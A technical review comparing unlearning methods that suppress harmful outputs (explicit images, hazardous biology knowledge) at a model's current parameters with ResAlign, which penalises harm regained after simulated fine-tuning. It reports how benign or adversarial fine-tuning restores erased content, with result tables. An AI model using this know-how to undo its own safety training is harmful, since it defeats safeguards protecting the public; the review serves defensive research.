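# Unlearning that minimises the harm a model regains after simulated fine-tuning, compared with suppressing harm only at its current parameters

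## Background: unlearning, fine-tuning and who fine-tunes a released model

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer shows a particular behaviour or piece of knowledge. Developers have applied it to language models that could help someone build a weapon, and to image generators that produce pornography or copy a living artist's style. They could instead clean the training data and retrain the model from scratch, but that takes a great deal of computation. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, report that retraining Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, on filtered images took 150,000 hours of GPU time, while their own unlearning method needs 1,000 short training steps. But people download unlearned models and train them further for their own purposes, which can bring the unwanted behaviour back.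 One proposed remedy is to simulate that further training during unlearning and minimise the harm that returns.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The symbol θ stands for all of them. A loss is a number that grows as the model does worse on some set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, so ordinary training takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

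### What counts as forgetting

Descriptions of unlearning usually start with two sets of examples. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds the data on which performance should stay the same. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, define the forget set as part of the original training data and the retain set as the rest. In practice, the forget set is defined more loosely. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, point out that a harmful example need not have been in the training data, because it stands for a general concept such as harmfulness. Developers can gather such examples from user complaints or from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke bad output.

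The term "unlearning" is used for two different aims. The first came from privacy law. When a person withdraws consent, the model should behave as if it had never seen that person's data, so the natural comparison is a second model retrained without the data. The second aim is only to stop the model from producing harmful output. Yao and colleagues pursue this aim, and they accept blank space or nonsense as a satisfactory reply to a harmful prompt, although a retrained model would be unlikely to give either. They add that retraining a large language model just to make the comparison is too expensive.

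Filtering harmful data out of training also does not guarantee that a model won't produce harmful output. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 tried to leave explicit images out of its training data, yet when Gandikota and colleagues ran it on a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 images. The detector flagged 796 from version 1.4, which was trained without that filtering. The filter may have missed many explicit images, so this result does not cleanly test what would happen if the training data contained none. Work on harm that returns after further training is mostly concerned with stopping harmful output, and "unlearning" has that sense here unless the context indicates otherwise.

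### The current-state objective

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, write the usual goal of safety-driven unlearning as

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the model fails to produce the harmful material. The second, R, is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities, and the positive number α sets the weight on R. Both terms are computed at θ, the model's current parameters, hence the name "current-state objective". The formula does not include any parameters the model might have later.

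R is included because it is easy to remove harm by damaging the whole model. Yao and colleagues report a failed run in which a language model, after about 1,000 batches of unlearning without such a term, gave nonsense in reply to both harmful prompts and ordinary factual questions. A common choice of R therefore penalises differences between the changed model's outputs and the original model's outputs on harmless prompts.

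The choice of harmful loss varies much more. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses training by moving the parameters at each step so that the model gets worse at reproducing harmful examples. It takes little compute and needs no examples of good answers, but its progress is hard to judge from the loss. In one of Yao and colleagues' runs, the loss on harmful examples had risen to about 60 after some 200 batches, yet the model kept giving harmful replies until about 1,000 batches, so a developer who watched only the loss would have stopped too early.

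Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, since the loss on an unwanted answer can grow without limit as the answer's probability shrinks. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a replacement, NPO, for the collapse this can cause. Preference training normally shows a model two answers to a prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected; NPO treats each forget example as a rejected answer and does without the preferred one. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives a formula for the loss that simplifies to

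$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{P_\theta}{P_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives the unwanted answer to a prompt from the forget set, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a fixed reference copy, β is a positive constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the forget set. As $P_\theta$ falls towards zero, so do the ratio $r$, the logarithm and the loss, whose lower bound is zero. The loss then changes the parameters less and less, whereas gradient ascent would keep changing them.

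A third approach, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), targets the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a layer computes while the model reads a text, rather than its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. On hazardous text, RMU pulls one layer's activations towards a fixed random vector so that later layers cannot use them. On other text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

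### Image generators

Much of the evidence on returning harm comes from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. To train such a model, developers take a captioned picture, add a random amount of random noise, and give the network the noisy picture, the caption and a number that indicates how much noise they added. The network must predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction,

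$$\|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t, p, t) - \epsilon\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $p$ the caption, $t$ the noise level, ε the noise actually added and $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ the network's guess. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and subtracts its own predictions little by little, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, to save computation.

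Gradient ascent also applies directly to image generators, where it raises the model's prediction error on harmful pictures. However, risky prompts and prompts close to them in meaning can then produce distorted, mosaic-like images.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, avoids this by giving the model a definite target. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise twice, once with the name of the unwanted concept $c$ as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the predictions is roughly what the concept contributes to the picture. ESD then trains the new model to predict

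$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)],$$

that is, the unprompted prediction shifted away from the concept, with η setting the size of the shift and θ* the frozen parameters. ESD has no chosen substitute to steer towards. Kumari et al. (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, do use one: they train the model to treat the unwanted concept like an "anchor" concept (plain paintings, say, in place of one painter's style).

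The choice of which parameters to change also matters in unlearning. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues change only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt's text influences the image. To erase nudity, they change the other layers, because explicit images can come from prompts with no mention of nudity.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In full fine-tuning, every parameter may change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead replaces selected weight matrices $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one, and trains only the correction $BA$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it (eight columns in $B$, eight rows in $A$) has only about 65,000 trainable parameters. Users can therefore fine-tune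 on modest hardware and share the correction as a small file.

A fine-tuning run's configuration includes the loss, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes), the learning rate (the size of the steps), the number of steps, and which parameters may change. Runs on image models are often short. By default, Li and colleagues test their unlearning method, ResAlign, against 200 steps of full fine-tuning, with one image per step.

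A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses the result. Li and colleagues proposed RMU for such closed models. A developer who publishes the weights cannot repeat the unlearning on the copies that other people fine-tune.

### Who fine-tunes, and why

Most people who fine-tune an image model mean no harm. They want it to draw their own dog, a friend's face or a particular style of illustration, and their data contain nothing objectionable. They have no reason to check whether the model is still safe after fine-tuning, and may discover a problem only when it produces an unwanted picture. The ResAlign experiments simulate this kind of fine-tuning with DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, two image collections that include human characters and artistic styles.

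Another user has a dataset with some harmful items in it. Perhaps an automatic download included them, or somebody planted them. Li and colleagues imitate this case by mixing sexually explicit pictures into harmless data in varying proportions.

Other people fine-tune a released model specifically to restore the harm. In the set-up of Gao and colleagues, such a person trains on samples from the forget set, which is the material the developer tried to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume an adversary who has unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude anyone able to spend a significant fraction of the cost of the original training, because such a person could build a model without safeguards instead. Within the compute limit, the adversary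 can vary the learning rate, the optimiser and the data until something works, so Tamirisa and colleagues test their method against up to 26 attacks.

Fine-tuning is usually labelled by its data, not by the user's motive. It is called harmful if the data contains examples of the unwanted behaviour, whether or not the user knows, and benign otherwise. A determined adversary is by far the hardest of these users to stop, so a method that works when an ordinary user fine-tunes the model may still fail against someone who trains on the forget set for an afternoon.

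### How researchers measure the harm

For image models, the main measure of harm is the inappropriate rate (IP), the share of generated images that a detector flags as unsafe when the model is given a fixed set of risky prompts. The prompts come from the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark, which *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) describes as a test for seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of the prompts contain no explicit term, so the rate also gives some indication of what users might see without seeking unsafe images.

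An IP figure is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) reports separate rates for the sexual prompts and the whole benchmark. Li and colleagues evaluate ResAlign on only the sexual prompts, using the NudeNet detector, and obtain 0.36 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 flagged images for the same model, or about 17% of the full 4,703 prompts. Different detector settings could explain some of the gap, but the difference in prompts is enough to rule out a direct comparison.

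The usual test of unlearning in language models is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. The questions cover precursors, neighbouring topics and components of dangerous knowledge rather than weapon recipes, on the assumption that a model that lacks these will also lack the rest. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, its score on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

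A high WMDP score can overstate how dangerous a model is, because building a weapon also takes the ability to put many steps together. A low score is ambiguous, because a model that has lost the knowledge and one that still holds it but can no longer use it to answer questions may both score 25%. Further training could distinguish the two, since a model that still holds the knowledge may need only a little training to recover it.

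Both measures evaluate one set of parameters at a time, so someone has to choose which set to evaluate. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues argued that erasure made a model's weights safe to distribute, because users who have the weights can switch off a filter but cannot as easily undo a change to the weights. Two years later Li and colleagues found that unlearned image models, including ESD, began producing erased content again after fine-tuning on entirely harmless pictures. The choice is therefore between judging unlearning at the parameters a developer releases and judging it at those the model is likely to reach after other people train it further.

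## The case for suppressing harm at the current parameters, and how it fares under fine-tuning

The first argument for suppressing harm only at a model's current parameters is that it takes less computation. Each step needs the gradients of two losses, one for harm and one for ordinary ability, both calculated at parameters the developer already has. The developer doesn't have to simulate fine-tuning during unlearning, or guess what data and learning rates other people will choose. Some methods don't even need step-by-step training. Unified concept editing (UCE), one of seven methods that Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) compare in *Unstable Unlearning*, uses a formula to calculate its change to an image generator's cross-attention weights.

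The target is also easy to check, since the developer can measure the inappropriate rate (IP), the share of images flagged as inappropriate, as soon as unlearning ends. The better methods do well on this measure. In the ResAlign experiments, Li and colleagues measured an IP of 0.3598 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.0677 after ESD, and 0.0183 after AdvUnlearn, a later method that trains against prompts designed to bypass the unlearning.

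Suppressing harm at the current parameters does little damage to a model's ordinary abilities. FID, a common check on image quality, measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. Li and colleagues report an FID of 16.90 for the original model, 16.88 for ESD and 18.31 for AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn also follows prompts a little less faithfully than the original, with a CLIP score, which rates the match between image and prompt, of 29.01 against 31.17. In language models, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only about one point.

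The case for suppressing harm only at the current parameters is strongest when the developer does not release the weights. If nobody fine-tunes the model, users only ever interact with it at those parameters, and an objective that also lowers harm after simulated fine-tuning uses compute, and perhaps sacrifices some ordinary ability, to protect against models that will never exist. A company that sells fine-tuning can still inspect each customer's data and repeat the unlearning where necessary, but it has to test each resulting model to know when. Developers also fine-tune their own models. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe developers alternating between teaching a model new concepts and erasing old ones, in which case each update may undo the previous erasure.

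### Image generators after harmless fine-tuning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned image models on DreamBench++ or DiffusionDB for 200 steps, the default in their harmless fine-tuning, so no model saw more than 200 different pictures. The table gives the average IP over three runs. Its last column shows how much of each method's original reduction in IP disappeared after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

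| Model | IP before fine-tuning | IP after DreamBench++ | IP after DiffusionDB | Share of reduction lost (DiffusionDB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.3598 | – | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0183 | 0.1038 | 0.2975 | 82% |
| ESD | 0.0677 | 0.1661 | 0.2209 | 52% |
| LCFDSD-NG | 0.0788 | 0.2238 | 0.2474 | 60% |
| SafeGen | 0.1199 | 0.3154 | 0.3344 | 89% |
| LCFDSD-LT | 0.1833 | 0.2467 | 0.2832 | 57% |

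Harm returned on both datasets with every method, including the two variants of LCFDSD, which is designed to make recovery harder by separating clean from harmful images in the model's internal space. These variants also produced noticeably worse images, with FIDs of 47.21 and 31.69.

Fine-tuning on DreamBench++ hardly changes the ranking of the methods, with only SafeGen and LCFDSD-LT swapping places. On DiffusionDB, AdvUnlearn drops from first place to fourth of five, and ESD takes the lead. The IP at release is therefore a fair guide to the ranking after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ but a poor one for DiffusionDB. Both datasets are harmless, and a developer choosing a method cannot know in advance which of them a user's data will resemble.

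Li and colleagues describe some of these relapses as "matching" the original model, citing AdvUnlearn on DiffusionDB and SafeGen on both datasets. This is roughly right for SafeGen but loose for AdvUnlearn, whose IP of 0.2975 is about 83% of the original's 0.3598. Harmless training might also change the original model's IP, so a better comparison would be with the original after the same fine-tuning. The main experiment has no such control, but in four other harmless runs, with different datasets and fine-tuning methods, the original's IP was between 0.3244 and 0.3645, always above AdvUnlearn's 0.2975. On a second measure, with other prompts and another classifier, AdvUnlearn rose from 0.0033 to 0.1233, two thirds of the original's 0.1850. These results suggest that AdvUnlearn lost most, but not all, of its protection.

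Suriyakumar and colleagues call the effect "concept resurgence" and looked for it more widely. They erased celebrities, a film character, everyday objects or unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each model on other random concepts of the same general kind. For instance, a model that had unlearned 100 celebrities was fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The scores below, for version 1.4, show how often the model still produced the erased material, as judged by a different classifier for each task.

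| Method | Celebrities, before → after | Objects, before → after | Unsafe content, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 | – |
| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
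| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

The most informative comparison is between EraseDiff and UCE on celebrities. Before fine-tuning, both almost never produced the erased celebrities, so no test at the current parameters could have separated them. After fine-tuning, EraseDiff produced them in 69% of cases and UCE in 0.4%. This is evidence against using results at the current parameters to predict results after fine-tuning, but it also shows that a method can keep concepts erased without simulating fine-tuning.

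Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that UCE is stable because its formula maps the name of the unwanted concept directly to a more general one, such as "a person", which works well when the concept depends on a particular word. Unsafe content has no such word. UCE's score for unsafe content barely changed, but it started at 0.649, so there was much less forgetting to lose. UCE was also among the four methods that showed what Suriyakumar and colleagues call incidental resurgence, in which a fine-tuned model draws an erased object when prompted for something else. For example, one model drew a car when asked for an aeroplane.

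The "unrelated" fine-tuning data in these experiments still has some connection to the erased content. Pictures of other celebrities are quite close to pictures of the erased ones, and DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB both contain human figures, which are somewhat related to nudity. The results show that fine-tuning on data without any unwanted content can restore that content, but not that any data will do so. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used MACE to erase ten celebrities, only 20 fine-tuning steps with 250 samples caused a resurgence.

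### Overlap and curvature

To explain the effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a diffusion model simple enough for proofs. They replace the network with a single matrix $W$, whose guess at the noise in a noisy picture $x_t$ is $Wx_t$. The noisy picture is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, ε is random noise and $\alpha_t$ runs from near 1 (almost clean) to near 0 (almost pure noise). The erased concept is a set of directions in the space of pictures, a subspace $\mathcal{C}$. Unlearning has succeeded when the model's guesses have no component in those directions, which in symbols is $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$, with $P_\mathcal{C}$ the projection onto $\mathcal{C}$.

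Fine-tuning then begins. The gradients from the new examples span a subspace $\mathcal{S}$, and the first cause of resurgence is overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$. Suriyakumar and colleagues prove that the part of the gradient that lies in the forgotten subspace satisfies

$$\|P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t\|_F \;\ge\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \lambda_{\min}(P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S}).$$

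The left-hand side is the strength of the push back into the erased directions. The leakage γ is the worst-case overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$, which is the squared length of the projection onto $\mathcal{C}$ of the direction in $\mathcal{S}$ that points least towards $\mathcal{C}$. When γ is above zero, the first fine-tuning step already writes into the subspace that unlearning had emptied.

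Curvature is the second cause, and it determines how far the parameters move in response to the push. Let λ be the largest variance of the fine-tuning pictures within the erased directions. The change to $W$ in those directions is then at least proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda + (1-\alpha_t)}.$$

The denominator is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If the new pictures vary little in the erased directions, λ is small, so the loss curves only slightly and the parameters must move a long way to reach the minimum. With $\alpha_t = 0.9$, for example, a variance of 1 gives a denominator of 1, and a variance of 0.01 gives 0.109, so the same push produces a change about nine times as large. New data that is almost unrelated to the erased concept can therefore still alter that concept a great deal.

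Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable. Their bound does not quite deliver this. Because γ takes the worst case, a single direction in $\mathcal{S}$ at right angles to $\mathcal{C}$ makes it zero, and such a direction must exist whenever $\mathcal{S}$ has more dimensions than $\mathcal{C}$. The bound then guarantees nothing, even if other directions overlap strongly. A direct calculation is more informative. The average gradient in this model is $2(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I)$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the noisy pictures. Once $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$, its part in the erased directions is

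$$-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_\mathcal{C},$$

whatever the pictures are. The added noise has components in every direction, including the erased ones, so learning to predict it always pushes against the unlearning. The linear model thus supports the claim of inevitability, but overlap cannot explain in it why one harmless dataset does more damage than another.

The analysis also cannot explain the gap between UCE and EraseDiff. Both bounds apply to any matrix with $P_\mathcal{C}W = 0$, however the developer arrived at it, whereas in the experiments the unlearning method made more difference than anything else. The curvature result describes how far the parameters would move to reach the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, but a fine-tuning run of 20 or 200 steps may stop well short of it. Suriyakumar and colleagues themselves leave open whether similar results hold for nonlinear models. Li and colleagues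 also attribute the return of harm to curvature, but to high curvature of the harmful loss rather than low curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

### Language models

Language models also regain erased knowledge, even when the fine-tuning data is much less related to it. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used NPO or RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on either GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, or AGNews, which contains news articles to sort by topic. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was measured at intervals during fine-tuning, which continued until the unlearned models did as well at the new task as the original model would.

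Both methods lost their effect along the way, although neither dataset has anything to do with biological weapons. RMU had the better forgetting score at the start and lost it faster, much as AdvUnlearn did on DiffusionDB. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the unlearned information. (Their own remedy trains the model to be insensitive to fine-tuning without simulating it.)

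*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that the topic of fine-tuning data affects how much unlearned knowledge a model recovers much less than many researchers had assumed. A benchmark called BLUR had sorted fine-tuning data into three levels of relevance and found more recovery at the higher levels. But its datasets differed in size, and because BLUR trained on each for one full pass, the larger ones produced more parameter updates. BLUR also measured recovery only at the end of the pass, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and used the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

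They propose that the form of the text matters more than its topic. Their main experiment uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A version of Llama 2 that had learned all of them unlearned ten authors, and the test was whether it would again give those authors' full names. Yoon and colleagues then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets:

- questions about the same ten authors that did not ask for their names, such as where one of them was born;
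- questions that did ask for a full name, but about other authors.

They scored similarity of form from 0 to 1, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another. The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23. Fine-tuning on the name questions consistently restored more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, it restored them within a few updates, whereas fine-tuning on the questions about the same authors restored none even after many updates, even though those questions and answers can contain the forgotten name. SCRUB suppressed the names much sooner than gradient ascent or NPO but allowed complete recovery.

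Yoon and colleagues attribute this to which words the unlearning suppresses. Each answer in the forget set consists of a stock phrase ("The full name of the author is ...") and the name. Unlearning raised the loss on the stock phrase more than the loss on the name, because only the phrase recurs in every answer. Training on other authors' names lowers the loss on the phrase again, and the model then recovers the forgotten name too. The gradients fit this explanation. On the unlearned model, gradients from the name questions about other authors point in much the same direction as those from the forgotten answers, which is the overlap described in the linear analysis, measured here in a real network.

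They also tested the explanation by using GPT-4o to paraphrase the forget set's questions in many ways, which lowered their similarity to the name questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps on the varied set, fine-tuning no longer brought the names back. Ordinary performance also improved, because forgetting took fewer steps. The unlearning loss still measured harm only at the current parameters, so the problem in this case was the forget data, not the current-state objective.

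It is less certain how much this account explains. The two TOFU sets differ in what they ask for as well as in syntax, so the kind of question could explain the result equally well. The evidence from BLUR is weaker. Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect of the Latin filler to its similarity score of 0.182, which is close to the 0.189 for the passages about Harry Potter, but scores this low may reflect little more than a shared alphabet. The filler result fits at least as well with the idea that almost any training disturbs a shallow suppression.

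If the syntax account is even partly right, it weakens the argument about companies that keep their weights. Such a company can reject fine-tuning data on a forbidden topic, but it will find it much harder to reject harmless questions that happen to resemble the forget set in form. Yoon and colleagues point out that rejecting them would also turn away legitimate customers. The company can still test the model after fine-tuning, which is the safer control.

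### Fine-tuning that brought nothing back

Whether a model relapses can depend on the text used for fine-tuning. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, examined close relatives of RMU that shift a model's activations on hazardous text along a chosen direction. They fine-tuned the unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 samples of text from the forget set, other text from the same field, or Wikipedia articles. Small amounts of either of the first two restored the knowledge fully, but the Wikipedia articles did not.

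However, the knowledge was still in the model. In the version that used a random direction, unlearning had cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%. Fine-tuning on five biology texts from the forget set raised it back to 59.0%, and fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts, which cannot have taught the model biology, raised it to 58.1%. Other directions were harder to undo. With one meant to make the model more truthful, the score was only 25.3% after fine-tuning on five biology texts. But Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may only mask the model's knowledge.

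The choice of retain set is a likely reason why fine-tuning on mathematics problems undid RMU in one study while fine-tuning on Wikipedia left related methods intact in another. Dang and colleagues took their retain set from another part of the same Wikipedia collection that they used for fine-tuning. Unlearning had already trained the model to process such text as the original model did, so fine-tuning on more of it would do little to change the altered layers. Unlearning may have given no such protection against fine-tuning on GSM8K or AGNews.

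The form of the fine-tuning data may also matter. Dang and colleagues presented each Wikipedia text as the reply to a request to write an article, which looks nothing like a WMDP question. A mathematics problem or a sorting task with a short answer is more similar. The amount of training also differed: one case used three passes over at most 1,000 samples, and the other used as much training as the model needed to master a new task. Dang and colleagues used LoRA, but this is unlikely to explain their result, because Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA restored forgotten answers faster than full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same unlearned models on GSM8K would help decide between these explanations.

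A second contrary result comes from models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model has a vision encoder, a language model, and a projector that connects them. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model recognising a person in photographs while keeping facts about that person learned from text. They changed only the encoder and projector. They first switched off the neurons that respond most to the forget set relative to other data, then trained some of the remaining parameters. They report that the forgotten visual knowledge is not easy to recover, even for an attacker with a few samples from the forget set, which is a harder test than an attacker with only harmless data.

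Switching neurons off may be part of the reason, since it removes some of the computation that redirecting an activation would leave in place. The task is also narrower, because the model has to lose only the link between a face and an identity. UCE similarly changes only the link between a word and an image. But a narrow edit is not enough by itself. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased celebrities with ESD, which also changed the cross-attention layers, the erasure was almost completely reversed.

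## The case for minimising regained harm: the objective and what it rewards

A model can pass every test at its current parameters θ and still be close to parameters at which it is harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that unlearned image generators become harmful again because the current-state objective measures harm only at θ, so training on harmless pictures may move the model to a nearby point where harm is high. Their method, ResAlign, therefore runs short fine-tuning trials during unlearning and penalises any rise in harm they cause.

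### The objective

Let L stand for the harmful loss and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ for the parameters that a simulated fine-tuning run reaches when it starts from θ. ResAlign's post-adaptation objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,[L(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L(\theta)].$$

The first two terms are the current-state objective. The bracket is the regained harm (harm after fine-tuning minus harm before it), and β sets its weight.

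The end point $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ depends on θ. If the simulated run consists of $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, then

$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \theta - \eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta^{(t)}), \qquad \theta^{(0)} = \theta,$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the fine-tuning pictures and $\theta^{(t)}$ the parameters after $t$ steps. A change to θ moves the starting point and, through it, every later gradient. To lower $L(\theta_{\text{FT}})$, a developer has to work out how the end point responds to the starting point, which in practice takes some approximation. To allow for the variety of later users, ResAlign averages over several simulated runs with randomly chosen data and configurations.

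Li and colleagues set L to the negative of the model's denoising error on pictures made from 150 harmful prompts, so minimising L is gradient ascent on that error. R is the squared difference between the current model's noise predictions and the original model's on 140 harmless prompts. A developer can substitute other losses, such as ESD's, without changing the rest of the objective.

Collecting the terms that contain L(θ) gives an equivalent form:

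$$(1-\beta)\,L(\theta) + \beta\,L(\theta_{\text{FT}}) + \alpha R(\theta).$$

Between 0 and 1, β divides a fixed amount of weight between harm at the current parameters and harm after simulated fine-tuning. At 0 the objective is the current-state objective, at 0.5 the two harms count equally, and at 1 current harm drops out. Above 1, the weight on current harm becomes negative, so the developer would be rewarding the model for being harmful on release.

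The formula includes R at θ but not at $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, so it does not require the fine-tuned model to remain useful. A model that broke whenever someone fine-tuned it would score very well, because a broken model also has a large denoising error on harmful pictures. ResAlign does not seem to have produced such a model, though the objective does not rule it out. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ResAlign model on five pictures of a particular dog, its pictures resembled that dog about as closely as the original Stable Diffusion's did after the same training, with similarity scores of 0.8605 for ResAlign and 0.8763 for Stable Diffusion.

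### Why regained harm cannot be the whole objective

Minimising the bracket alone is not enough, because a model that is already harmful has little harm to regain. The original Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in harmful pictures well, so its harmful loss is already near its maximum and further training can hardly raise it.

The same thing happens with the inappropriate rate (IP). In four fine-tuning runs that taught the models a new subject or style, the original model's regained harm was between about −0.035 and 0.005. ResAlign's model had an IP of 0.0014 before fine-tuning and between 0.0011 and 0.0050 afterwards. The original regained less harm than ResAlign's model in three of the four runs, so ranking the two by regained harm alone would usually have favoured the original, even though it had not been made safe and drew unsafe pictures at least 60 times as often after every run.

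The term L(θ) prevents this if β is not too large. Li and colleagues trained ResAlign with six values of β and measured IP after harmless fine-tuning on two datasets.

| β | Weight on harm now (1 − β) | IP after DreamBench++ | IP after DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.094 | 0.181 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.038 | 0.096 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.083 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.061 |
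| 1.0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.241 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the IP by about four fifths on DreamBench++ and by two thirds on DiffusionDB. This is good evidence that the simulated runs contribute something, since the other parts of the objective stay the same. The smaller differences are less reliable. From 0.3 to 0.5 the IP rises on one dataset and falls on the other, and from 0.5 to 0.7 the reverse happens, so these results give a developer little reason to prefer any particular value between 0.3 and 0.7. Li and colleagues conclude only that anything from 0.3 to 0.9 works well.

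When β is 1.0, the protection largely disappears. On DiffusionDB, the result is slightly worse than that of ESD, which doesn't simulate fine-tuning and ended at 0.2209. Li and colleagues suggest that such a large β may give too little weight to the model's current harmfulness and make training unstable.

The first part of this explanation is puzzling, because with β at 1 the objective contains only ordinary ability and harm after fine-tuning, which is what the test measures. If the developer could minimise that objective accurately, ignoring current harm should not matter in the test, so the failure is probably in the minimisation. The gradient of L(θ) is easy to compute, whereas the gradient of $L(\theta_{\text{FT}})$ is estimated from a few short runs, and at β = 1 training relies on that estimate alone to reduce harm. Giving current harm a weight of just 0.1 lowered the IP on DiffusionDB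 from 0.241 to 0.061, which fits the idea that the direct gradient steadies the training. Li and colleagues do not report the IP of the β = 1 model before fine-tuning, which would help to settle the matter by showing whether unlearning failed from the start or harm came back later.

### An illustrative example

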